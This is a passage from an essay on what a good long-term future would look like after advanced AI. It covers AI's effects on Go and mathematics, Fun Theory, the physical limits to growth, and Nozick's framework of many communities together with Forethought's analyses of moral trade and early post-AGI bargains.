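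The evidence from Go, a board game of surrounding territory, is more mixed. Japanese leisure surveys recorded a long fall in the number of players, but it began in the 1980s, decades before Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Go programs seem to have improved professional play. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a Go program would have chosen. The professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves tended to be better than earlier new moves had been.

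The study used a program to rate play, so a player who had memorised the openings that a program usually plays would score well. It also cannot show that players enjoyed the game more. But it is evidence against the fear that people would stop trying to improve once they could no longer be the best.

Lee himself did retire, in November 2019, telling the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He also had a long-running dispute with the Korean professional association, so AI may not have been his only reason. Ke Jie, the top-ranked player when AlphaGo beat him in 2017, kept competing.

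Ridge's distinction helps to explain why Lee's reaction was unusual. A strong human opponent is still an engaging challenge, even if a computer could beat both players. But a person who plays to reach the highest standard set by any human or machine can no longer succeed. Very few players ever had a realistic hope of doing that, so its loss matters a great deal to a few champions but hardly affects other players.

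These players also live in a world where other things are at stake. Professionals earn their living from tournaments, and an amateur may be a doctor with patients to treat the next morning. For most people, chess is a break from responsibilities to others, so its popularity is weak evidence of how they would feel if games were the most serious thing they did.

### Mathematics in 2026

Nobody needed Kasparov to find checkmates, so Deep Blue did not make a useful service redundant. Mathematics is different, because other people use its results and mathematicians want to know the answers. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, describes how quickly machines began to supply those answers. In May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids in September, and hundreds of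 further results in October.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had worked with the company's AI system, Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within a day, although no human had read it through. A draft in ordinary prose ran to 250,000 pages. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that Alpöge thought the draft was "slop" and did not want to dump it on his colleagues.

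Kit Yates, a mathematician and broadcaster, compared the announcement to "Move 37", a move by AlphaGo against Lee that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the announcement as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. The shock was similar, but Go players could replay Move 37 and learn from it the same evening, while the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

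Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had described the change a month earlier in an interview called "No More Heroes". He expected mathematics to enter an industrial era of very large projects, and found "something romantic" in the older picture of Andrew Wiles working alone in an attic for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem. He said exciting things were becoming possible, but "some things are being lost". De Toffoli and Duede report that many mathematicians are deeply unhappy about the new results, and mention the worry that mathematics may no longer need people.

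These reactions are close to what Hurka's account would predict. Mathematicians can still set themselves problems as hard as before, but if they fail, an AI may now find the answer anyway. However, the evidence consists mostly of remarks by a few prominent people within weeks of a startling event. Some of the mathematicians' unhappiness may also be about losing money or status. Chess players have had decades to get used to their machines, and mathematicians may adjust as well.

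Several mathematicians are already looking for a different way to be useful. In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer of 2026, Tao argued that his profession should care less about who proves something first and more about what he calls digestion, which includes explaining and checking results. He thinks the most valuable part of digestion is giving a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". Cutts makes a similar point, saying that mathematicians have been "telescope and astronomer in one" and that AI is now taking over as the telescope.

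De Toffoli and Duede go further and redefine proof as something that people can share and understand, so the machine's 17 million lines do not count as one. This resembles the moment in Suits's story when people decide that houses built by human beings are more valuable. The theorem is true whether or not the argument for it counts as a proof, and an engineer who only needs the result loses nothing by using the machine's version. But the mathematicians have a better case than Suits's carpenters, because a proof that people can follow gives them an understanding that the unreadable one does not, while a hand-built house shelters them no better than any other.

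For now, someone who looks for a clear proof of the Riemann hypothesis is doing more than playing a game. Machines will probably learn to write good explanations too, and mathematicians would then lose this job. Students would still have to work to understand the explanations, at least until a machine could put the knowledge straight into their brains. A mathematician who mainly wanted to understand prime numbers would have more to enjoy in that world than in this one, but one who had hoped to be the person who explained them to everyone else would have lost what Lee lost.

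## Improvement without an end point

A mathematician who loses one problem to a machine can take up another, as long as there are always more. Some writers think a good future would be similar, with people improving their world for ever. They would answer premise 5 by denying that a lasting civilisation has to run out of things to do.

An early version of this idea comes from Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop who believed that God is infinite, so a soul moving closer to God always has further to go. In *The Life of Moses*, he suggests that human perfection may consist in continual growth in goodness. The philosopher Leibniz extended the idea to the whole world. In a short text that Donald Rutherford translated as *On the Continually Increasing Perfection of the World* (2014), he writes that the world keeps getting better rather than moving in a circle. He adds that staying in the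 same state, "however elevated", would only put him in a stupor, because happiness requires continual progress.

Progress could continue for ever even if the quality of a life had an upper limit. If quality rose from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8, closing half the remaining gap to 1 each time, it would keep rising but never reach 1. After 20 steps, however, the gap would be less than a millionth, and nobody would notice another improvement. Leibniz wanted progress to bring new pleasures, which improvements too small to notice would not provide.

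In *A Modern Utopia*, Wells (1905) turns the idea into advice for people who design societies. He complains that earlier utopias were perfect and static, with one happy generation following another just like it "until the Gods grew weary". He thinks that after Darwin a utopia must be "not static but kinetic", with each arrangement a stage towards a better one. His own utopia still has a good deal of fixed structure, including a world state with a central index of all its inhabitants.

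### Fun Theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, tried to work out what unending improvement would be like for the people living through it. He wrote a series of blog posts about this, which he called Fun Theory, between December 2008 and January 2009. His summary, *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), advises anyone imagining a utopia to picture an ordinary day there after the novelty has worn off. A tired peasant would be delighted to hear that nobody in heaven has to work, but might be restless two months later.

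The first example, in *High Challenge* (2008), is an imagined computer game that some programmers make difficult while others write software to help players through the difficult parts. If easier were always better, the ideal game would be a screen that displayed "YOU WIN" for ever. The essay favours replacing bad work with better work over abolishing effort.

Some goals are worth reaching as quickly as possible. If an alien offered a cure for cancer for thirty dollars, Yudkowsky says, a researcher who had spent twenty years looking for one should take it. But a civilisation can cure cancer only once. For the long run, he wants goals that are good to pursue as well as good to achieve, so that the value lies in the whole course of events and not just in the final state. One reader objected that the final state includes people's memories of what came before. But an engineer could supply false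 memories of a race, and Yudkowsky wants the race to have real opponents, a real chance of losing and a runner who makes the effort.

People who keep learning might still run out of things to learn. Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* (2008) discusses Peer, the character in Egan's novel who rewires his own mind. Before taking up carpentry, Peer mastered higher mathematics, wrote more than 300 comic operas and studied the brain for 67 years. He has now made 162,329 table legs. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying, partly because the last leg taught Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the others.

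Yudkowsky writes that learning uses up fun. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time discovers general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that shifts a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A second cube is still a puzzle, but those ideas are no longer new, and a larger cube has few others to offer. A cleverer person runs out of new ideas faster, but can also understand more. A chimpanzee can spend its life on tasks that would bore a human, but it cannot understand the cube at all. As a mind grows, it finds old problems too easy but can take on hard ones that were once impossible. Yudkowsky therefore wants people to become more intelligent over time, slowly enough to absorb what they have learned.

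Yudkowsky looks to mathematics for a hint that the supply of new problems is endless. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer with a fixed number of internal states. The Busy Beaver number for a given number of states is the most steps any such machine can take if it starts with a blank memory and eventually stops. For one to four states, the numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five, it is 47,176,870, which was only believed when Yudkowsky wrote and was proved by an online collaboration in 2024. No single program can calculate the number for every size, so no method will ever make all the remaining cases routine.

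Yudkowsky calls the Busy Beaver argument suggestive but not conclusive, and admits that a life spent studying slightly larger Turing machines might not be an adventure. A reader of *Complex Novelty* thought solving one irrelevant mathematical problem after another would be no better than carving table legs. The reader added that once people could copy insights from mind to mind, they could take pride only in discoveries that were new to everybody. Mathematicians are already close to that position. The Busy Beaver argument supports the claim that there will always be new problems, but it gives no reason to think that people will always care about the answers.

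### The people of the Culture

The Culture, a society in the novels of Iain M. Banks, is perhaps the best-known utopia in science fiction. Its people have health, beauty, abundant goods and glands that release pleasant drugs on command, and most choose to die after about four centuries. Superintelligent machines called Minds run their ships and cities. Banks writes that the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from its own resources is "the urge not to feel useless". It satisfies this urge by helping less advanced civilisations, secretly or openly.

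Yudkowsky, in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), complains that the Minds have taken over as the main characters. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who could defeat the White Witch without the four children who are supposedly the heroes. Likewise, the Minds could do the Culture's good works better and faster than its humans can. Rescuing people also cannot give life a lasting purpose if everyone is eventually rescued. Yudkowsky thinks human beings should gradually grow into Minds themselves. Until then, he would keep superintelligences out of human affairs or change human emotions so that being unnecessary didn't bother people.

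A reader pointed out that among six billion human beings, at least one would ask to become a Mind immediately rather than grow gradually. Allowing this would make everyone else a minor character again, but preventing it would require an authority that decides how intelligent other people may become. Another reader thought the Culture's humans needed the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky prefers a well-chosen set of stable rules that are the same for everyone, so that no guardian has to manage individual lives. Those rules would still have to constrain people who had become far more capable than their neighbours.

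### How long a life could keep improving

People get used to good fortune. Some studies have found that lottery winners are not much happier than anyone else within a few years. In *Continuous Improvement* (2009), Yudkowsky asks whether a life could improve fast enough to stay ahead of this effect. People also tend to notice changes in proportion to what they already have. An extra candle is obvious in a room with one candle but hard to notice in a room with hundreds. If the same is true of happiness, people may need their lives to improve by a fixed percentage each year, which would make each year's required gain larger than the last.

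Suppose that the value of a life grows with the cube of the size of the brain, so a brain ten times as large can have a life 1,000 times as good. If the life improves by 2% a year, it takes about 350 years to become 1,000 times as good. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms, which allows at most 80 tenfold increases in brain size, so the improvement could continue for about 28,000 years. That is an overestimate, because it assumes the brain starts as a single atom. A human brain already has about 10^26 atoms, which leaves 54 tenfold increases, or about 19,000 years.

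Someone content with a fixed improvement each year could keep getting it for much longer. If each mind and the population both grew by a constant amount per year, the combined size of all minds would grow with the square of time. Settlers spreading through space at a constant speed would reach a volume that grew with the cube of time. A reader replied that, according to current physics, the information a sphere can hold is limited by its surface area, which would grow only with the square. That would be just enough to support the minds' growth for as long as the settlers kept spreading. But most galaxies will stay permanently out of reach because the universe's expansion is accelerating, so even this growth would end.

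People could also keep each improvement at the same percentage but space the improvements further apart. If a life became 10% better in years 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, after a billion years it would have improved 30 times and be about 17 times as good as at the start. It would always have another improvement ahead. But by then the gap between improvements would be more than 500 million years, and it is doubtful that anyone could look forward to the next one.

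### What has to stop growing

The same arithmetic applies to whole economies. At 2% a year, an economy grows by a factor of 10 to the power 70 when 1.02 to the power *t* equals that number, so

*t* = 70 × ln(10) / ln(1.02) ≈ 8,100 years.

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), estimates that the Milky Way has at most 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. After 8,100 years, each atom would therefore have to support nearly two economies the size of today's. Bringing more atoms from other galaxies in that time would require faster-than-light travel. Slower growth only postpones the problem, since an economy growing at 0.1% a year would reach the same size in about 161,000 years.

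Energy would run out sooner. Do the Math, a blog about physics and growth, calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the sun's entire output in about 1,350 years. Demand would grow tenfold every century, so 11 centuries later it would equal the output of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy. Most of those stars are too far away for anyone to reach by then.

An economist might answer that wealth can grow without adding more things. When Yudkowsky objected that the number of atoms is limited, Hanson replied that he knew of "no law limiting economic value per atom". People will pay more for a better song even if it uses no more material.

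In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* (2021), Karnofsky tries to take this reply as far as it can go. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy could be a person for whom every second is that good. Growth of 2% a year would reach this total in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be about 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky does not claim to have proved this impossible, but he thinks a civilisation that understood value well enough to do it would arrange matter in the best way it could and quickly approach the limit, instead of improving by 2% a year for thousands of years.

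A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *This Can't Go On*, who had written a paper on the subject with Anders Sandberg, argued that physics also limits what ideally efficient emulations of human brains could achieve. The commenter expected a fairly pessimistic upper limit on exponential growth beyond 10,000 years, even at rates far below 2%.

None of this prevents new knowledge or art from appearing at a steady rate. A library of fixed size eventually has to discard old books to make room for new ones, but it will not run out of possible books. There are about 10 to the power 2,954 ways to fill a page with 2,000 characters from an alphabet of 30. Almost all are gibberish, but if only one in 10 to the power 2,000 were worth reading, good pages would still vastly outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. The number is finite, so a civilisation of fixed size would eventually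 have to repeat itself, as Bostrom's argument about closed systems implies, but that could take an extremely long time.

Discoveries differ in importance, however, and the most important may come first. Physicists might find the basic laws of nature and have only details left to work out, while mathematicians still had infinitely many theorems to prove. Both would keep making discoveries, but the physicists might reasonably say that their subject had stopped improving.

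Relationships have no obvious quantity that needs to grow. A fifty-year friendship can be worth continuing even if the friends don't become closer each year. One reader of *Continuous Improvement* expected that large enough ups and downs would satisfy him, because his memory was too poor for them to become boring. Leibniz would have thought this insufficient, because it provides variety without progress.

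### Whether a rising trend is good in itself

If Leibniz is right, a civilisation that stopped improving would have lost something even if everyone in it lived wonderfully. In *The Shape of History*, Masny tests a related belief by imagining two histories with the same contents in opposite orders. Humanity moves from hardship to flourishing in one and from flourishing to hardship in the other. The same people could live in both and be equally well off, only at different times. Many people feel that the improving history is better, although both contain the same total good.

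Masny denies that an upward pattern in itself makes a history better. If people lived like mayflies, each generation would die and vanish before the next hatched, so none could affect another. Their lives would improve over the centuries if storms happened to become rarer, and get worse if storms became more common. Masny finds these two histories equally good. Improvement and decline also seem equally good if only the taste of food changes over thousands of years.

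Philosophers have also suggested that a person's later success can redeem an earlier struggle. Masny doubts that this extends to history, because the lessons people have learned from centuries of racial and sexual discrimination don't cancel what the victims suffered. Redemption also can't explain every case in which improvement seems better than decline. Suppose an unequal society becomes equal because it happens to discover resources that mainly help the poor, while an equal society becomes unequal through neglect. The second history seems worse, even though nobody in the first struggled for equality or learned anything.

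Masny concludes that what matters is whether people preserve valuable parts of their culture, such as equality, languages, traditions and shared projects. Decline usually involves more failures to preserve these things than improvement does. Masny accepts that, on this view, a declining history could be worse overall than an improving one even if every person in it were better off, provided the failures of preservation were serious enough. Readers who think only well-being matters will reject this implication.

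This account would face a problem if people also thought that a history of improvement was better than one that stayed at the same level. Masny replies that some things survive only by developing. Artists who only copied old paintings would not be keeping art alive, and doctors cannot continue the fight against malaria without looking for better treatments. A long period without improvement is therefore usually a sign of neglect.

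It would be a much weaker sign at technological maturity. Once doctors have eradicated malaria, they aren't neglecting medicine by failing to reduce it further. A mature civilisation could have living art and active friendships while its standard of living stayed constant, and Masny's account gives no reason to think worse of it for that constancy. The account relies on judgements about imaginary cases, which Masny admits not everyone will share, but the mayfly example makes it hard to believe that an upward trend is valuable regardless of its cause.

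Leibniz's remark about stupor and Yudkowsky's Fun Theory are about individual lives, and a society can stay equally good while every life in it improves. A university may be equally good for centuries although each student learns a great deal, because students leave and new ones arrive. In a civilisation where nobody died, either the population would have to grow or people would have to develop very slowly.

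Masny's last example is about how to approach a limit. Compound X is a resource that would greatly improve life everywhere but eventually run out. If only the total amount of good mattered, people could use most of it immediately or save it for later. Masny recommends introducing it gradually, because a civilisation that got used to plenty and then lost it would probably lose valuable practices too. A civilisation nearing the limits of growth would have the same reason to slow down before it had to shrink.

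### Dynamism and the rules beneath it

In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), Virginia Postrel turned the preference for open-ended change into a political position. She contrasts dynamism, in which people constantly create, discover and compete, with stasis, in which authorities try to keep society on a planned course or return it to an earlier one. One of her examples is beach volleyball, which people developed for fun and no planner would have thought to order.

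*We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (Toner, 2025) applies this contrast to AI. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, found that Postrel's book explained much of the fight over AI safety in 2023 and 2024. She thinks there is plenty to criticise in the AI safety community's ideas, and that contrasting dynamism with stasis is a clearer way to criticise them. For example, a rule that let only a few licensed companies build advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it would also protect those companies from competitors. A critic can object to that protection without believing that AI is harmless.

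Postrel wants people to be able to make lasting commitments that others can understand and enforce, and to create more specific rules of their own within a shared framework. Her dynamism therefore doesn't imply that faster change is always better. An inventor, for example, needs to know that a contract signed today will still count next year, and the neighbours need some way to make the inventor pay for any damage.

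Very rapid change can undermine such commitments. In the repeated game between two states, fear of later punishment kept both to their bargain only if each valued next year more than half as much as this one. Suppose both value next year 0.9 times as much as this one, but each year there is a 50% chance that some invention changes the game so completely that old bargains no longer matter. The weight on next year's punishment then falls to 0.45, and both states do better by breaking the agreement. With a 10% chance, the weight would be 0.81 and cooperation would survive. Alvin Toffler similarly warned in *Future Shock* (1970) that change could come too fast for people and institutions to adapt.

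A dynamic society also has to prevent extinction and permanent dictatorship, because either would end all further experiments. Defenders of an open society may therefore need some of the control they distrust, such as limits on weapons that could kill everyone. Whoever enforces the limits would have power over everybody else, so the rules would have to restrain the enforcers as well.

### A process that restores itself

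A process can be stable too, if it tends to recover after a disturbance. In science, for example, researchers have replaced many of their theories and sometimes believe false results for years, but others eventually repeat the experiments and correct the mistakes. The practice of checking conclusions survives even as the conclusions change. Masny quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who similarly describes a culture's survival as "successful change."

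Gregory of Nyssa wrote that people climbing a hill of sand make no progress, however hard they try, because their feet keep slipping back, whereas someone standing on rock can climb. In a civilisation, the rock would be the rules that let people criticise, experiment and correct mistakes. A viatopia, Forethought's term for a society able to steer towards a very good future without having chosen its destination, would need similar rules.

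This kind of stability requires that nothing the process produces can destroy the rules. A company that grew rich through open competition might buy the legislature, and a person who became a Mind might no longer need anybody's consent. Preventing voters from changing the voting laws, as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, would guard against some of this. But a society would also need some slow and difficult way to correct mistakes in those laws, which would give an opening to someone who wanted to abolish them.

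As in the two-state example, an open society that kept changing forever would need either to recover from its falls or to become steadily safer. Technological maturity might make it safer, because dangerous inventions would stop appearing while people continued to write songs, prove theorems and make friends, which rarely threatens a government. New religious and political ideas sometimes do bring governments down, but a society that banned them for safety would lose one of its main ways of discovering its mistakes.

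## A future divided among many societies

A civilisation could also discover its mistakes by letting many societies try different ways of living at once. People could leave the ones that failed, and nobody would have to decide in advance which was best. Robert Nozick defends a future of this kind in "A Framework for Utopia", the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He lists about three dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Frank Sinatra, and finds it incredible that any one society could be best for all of them.

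Under Nozick's framework, people may found any community that others are willing to join, run it by their own rules, and leave it when they like. Nobody may impose a vision of the good life on anyone else by force. These are the only universal rules, so a commune may require its members to share their income equally, and a village may restrict which books circulate there, although Nozick thinks a national government has no right to do either.

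Even someone who believes in a single best society has a reason to accept a future divided among many. Nozick compares people who try to design a perfect society to cavemen planning the best possible society for all time. He would rather let communities compete for members, so that unpopular ones shrink and others copy the successful ones. Competition might disappoint some utopians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he observed in 1978 that only about 6% of Israeli adults had chosen to live on a kibbutz. He suspected that socialists are tempted to impose their ideal on everyone because they expect too few volunteers.

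### What would hold the framework together

Somebody has to stop communities from invading their neighbours or locking their members in. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, a post on a libertarian blog, gives both jobs to the state. Nozick calls the framework equivalent to a minimal state, which does little beyond protecting people's freedom, property and contracts, but the political theorist Chandran Kukathas disagrees. Nozick also allows that the framework might have no central authority. If it does have one, that authority is a monopoly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he mentions no constitutional limits on it. People who left a bad community would still be unable to leave a bad enforcer. AGI might provide the means to enforce the framework permanently. The framework could then last a very long time, and whoever controlled those means would be a singleton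 in Bostrom's sense.

Leaving also has to be a realistic option. Nozick admits that moving is expensive, that people may not know what other communities are like, and that some communities will try to keep their members from finding out. He also sees that "If you don't like it here, leave" is a weaker reply than "don't join" to someone who has spent half a lifetime in a place that then changes its rules. He suggests that people joining a community could make a contract requiring it to pay them an agreed amount if it later departs from a specified structure. The money could cover the cost of moving away.

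Children never get to negotiate such a contract. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Those children could legally leave the community as adults, but with less schooling than most people competing for the same jobs. To give children a real chance to leave, the enforcer would have to guarantee them some knowledge of the outside world and some means of living in it. A community founded to escape that world would regard this as the kind of interference the framework was supposed to prevent.

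Technology that can design minds would make the problem much harder. Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world by imagining it, and its inhabitants can leave for worlds they imagine themselves. He notices that a creator could imagine people who would never leave because they want above all to live in that world, "even though in it they are abject slaves". Nozick excludes such cases from the thought experiment, but a real civilisation would have to prevent them. The right to leave protects only people who are able to want to leave, so the enforcer would need to restrict how communities shape the minds of their children and their AIs.

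A popular community could also absorb the others without force. Nozick considers one in which the total benefit grows with the square of the membership. If the members share it equally, each person gets 1,000 units in a community of 1,000 and 2,000 in a community of 2,000. Everyone therefore has a reason to move to larger communities until only one is left. Nozick would accept this outcome as long as everyone had chosen it. But if the last community later became oppressive, its members would have nowhere to go, so the framework would be safer if it always reserved some territory for new communities.

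Territory in space raises the same issue. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* warns that if whoever reaches a star first can claim it, most of space could go to the few most willing and able to grab it. Dividing space equally would prevent this but would give many resources to people who had no use for them or would use them to do harm.

### How much value a pleasant world could miss

If the framework held and most people found a community they liked, the result would be close to the common-sense utopia described at the beginning. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at Forethought and co-author on *No Easy Eutopia*, think such a future would miss most of the attainable value, partly because a future's value may depend on multiplying several factors rather than adding them.

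Suppose there are five factors, such as happiness, freedom, variety, the size of the population and the treatment of digital minds, and that each can range from 0 to 1. If all five are at half their maximum, the value of the future is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03,

or about 3% of the best. Averaging the factors would have given 50%. A future with four perfect factors and one at 0.1 also does badly, because its value is only 10%. To reach half of the best, a civilisation that did equally well on everything would need about 87% on each factor.

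Forethought uses a version of this model in which each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The average future is again worth about 3%, and even a future better than three quarters of the alternatives may be worth only 3.4%.

These results depend heavily on the five factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about population and freedom. If all five factors always rose and fell together, the average would be one sixth, or about 17%, and the chance of getting at least half the maximum would rise from less than one in 1,000 to about 13%. It is also unclear whether the factors multiply. Forethought offers the analogy that severe depression can spoil a life that is otherwise going well. But a world of free and happy people who were all rather alike would not seem nearly worthless.

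A separate argument depends on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources can do twice as much good, without limit. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is an example. Forethought puts the number of galaxies within reach at 20 billion, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. The resources would also have to go to almost exactly the right use, because the best experiences may be far better than good ones. Dostoevsky wrote that a person could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy.

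On a bounded view, value levels off as resources increase. The table compares the two views in a case where several groups divide everything equally and each considers what the others do with their shares neither good nor bad. It shows what each group achieves as a percentage of what it could have achieved with everything. For the bounded view, the value of a share *r* is *r*/(*r* + 0.01), so the first hundredth of all resources gets a group halfway to the upper limit.

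| Number of groups | Linear view | View that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 92% |
| 100 | 1% | 51% |

A divided future is therefore nearly ideal for people who think value levels off early, provided there aren't too many groups, but a severe loss for people who think value grows linearly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that few plausible views are so easy to satisfy, because a bounded view must also account for bad things. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star is enough to get halfway to the upper limit, and that misery counts separately on the same scale. One star's worth of misery then takes away half the maximum, even if the other 10²² stars within reach are full of happy people. If the view instead subtracts the bad from the good before levelling off the total, a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, would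 become mostly great with the addition of one pleasant solar system. These difficulties are real, but they come from applying a formula to cases far outside anyone's experience, and few people drawn to common-sense utopia have such a formula in mind.

### Trading with people who want something else

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people could reach a near-best future even though it is a small target. They doubt that everyone would agree on the right values, even with superintelligent advisers and plenty of time to think. People who start with similar values could end up disagreeing widely after long reflection, just as two people who set out from the same place will be close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

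They are more hopeful about moral trade, in which people with different values exchange things so that each gets more of what they consider good. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, whereas a simple vote might have given the minority nothing. Groups could also trade because they differ in which places they prefer, how long they can wait or which risks they accept.

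Some groups could even share the same resources. If one wants beings to be blissful and another wants them to be wise, they could create beings who are both. Sharing works less well for groups with linear views that each demand a very specific use of matter. Even a perfect compromise between two such groups of equal size would only double what each could have achieved alone. Similar values can also make a deal harder. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, so no act of worship serves both. Either of them could make a better bargain with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

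MacAskill once thought that a surviving civilisation would achieve less than 1% of the value it could have. Partly because of these arguments, he now puts the figure at 5 to 10%. He still expects most of the value to be lost, since trade can only help values whose supporters have something to offer. Majorities may also ban what minorities care about most. Most rich countries, for instance, prohibit the sale of psychedelic drugs, which some people value highly but the majority does not. Nozick's framework would help, because the minority could allow such things in a community of its own.

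Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not, she could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. She could mistreat the animals within her own borders, so a rule against attacking other communities would not stop her.

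A small number of carried-out threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and 99% on good things. If bad things matter as much as good ones, the future's value falls from 100 to 99 − 1 = 98. If they matter 100 times as much, it falls to 99 − 100 = −1, and the future is worse than nothing. People with good values may also refuse to make threats, and lose most of their resources to people who do. Forethought concludes that if civilisation could prevent such threats, trade would probably produce a mostly great future according to every view it considers except the linear ones.

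Today's laws against blackmail and extortion cover some of the ways Alice might threaten Bob, but the others are hard to define. If she keeps animals in terrible conditions, an inspector may be unable to tell whether she is doing it to threaten Bob or just to farm. A ban on cruelty everywhere would remove the problem, but it would be another universal rule that some communities would reject.

### Goods that everyone values a little

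Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes gains from trade that come from what people value in common. For example, a million people might each own a distant galaxy. Each could fill it with simulations of themselves, worth 1 unit to the owner and nothing to anyone else, or with flourishing strangers, worth a thousandth of a unit to each of the million people. Each person gets 1 unit if everyone chooses simulations of themselves, but a million thousandths, or 1,000 units, if everyone chooses strangers. Rather selfish people would therefore agree to spend everything on others, as long as the group had more than 1,000 people.

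The flourishing strangers are a moral public good, meaning something many people want to exist for moral reasons. Public goods are hard to provide because everyone would rather someone else contribute. Anyone who broke the agreement would gain 1 unit from their own galaxy and lose only a thousandth of a unit.

A contract that took effect only if everyone signed would remove this temptation, but a single refusal would void it. Even if each of the million people had a one in a million chance of refusing, the contract would fail about 63% of the time. If only 90% of them had to sign, most people could expect the contract to succeed without their signature. People who could edit their own values might stop caring about strangers before negotiations began, so that nobody would ask them to contribute.

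Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely but keeping governments that can tax people to fund what voters choose. This is a problem for Nozick, who holds that the framework may not force one community to support another. A purely voluntary framework would probably underfund moral public goods. A framework that could levy taxes would fund them better, but it would also give communities more reason to fight for control of it.

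How much such agreements would improve the future depends on what people want. Many people today seem to give away a fairly fixed share of their money regardless of how much good it does, so they would give no more under an agreement that multiplied the effect of each gift. Others might prefer an agreement among fewer people. Someone who valued benefits to their own nation 100 times as much as benefits to the world would gain more by joining with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people everywhere. Groups could also agree on bad aims, such as punishing wrongdoers too harshly.

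### Bargains that have to come early

A divided future also needs a first division, and the powers that have to agree on it may be willing to do so only while they don't know who is going to win. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse supposes that the United States and China each have a 50% chance of becoming completely dominant after AGI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. He assumes that each country cares about orders of magnitude, so that going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each as a guaranteed

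√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units.

An equal split would guarantee each side 5,000. Each should accept it unless it believes its own chance of winning is above about 92%. Once the winner is clear, that side no longer has a selfish reason to share.

But it would have a strong reason to break an earlier promise. Moorhouse suggests that the two powers could grow in step, so that fear of punishment would still deter both of them, as in the repeated game, or build a joint enforcer like the one Assadi considers. A more modest agreement might cover only the next 20 years, though both would then have an incentive to race for a stronger position before it expired. He is unsure whether any of this would work but is "more hopeful than not".

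Individuals could make early bargains too. Moorhouse imagines one person who would be especially eager to do good if objective moral truths exist, and another whose motives do not depend on whether they do. They could agree that the second will pay the first if an AI they both trust eventually concludes that such truths exist, and that the first will pay the second if it concludes that they do not. Each would have more money in the situation where they most wanted it.

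Early bargains can also go badly wrong. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. In a future without wages, such a loss would be permanent. Moorhouse suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim. This seems wise, because it allows some useful bargains while preventing anyone from giving up their whole claim.

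In a reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a reader, OscarD, worries that rival powers would carry war, threats and wasteful competition into space. He would prefer the United States and China to build a single superintelligence together and direct it towards the good. That would remove the rivalry, but also the protection that division offers if they were mistaken about what is good. Neither plan would work with an agent like Carlsmith's locust, which wants nothing that a bargain could give it.

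### Whether the standard is too high

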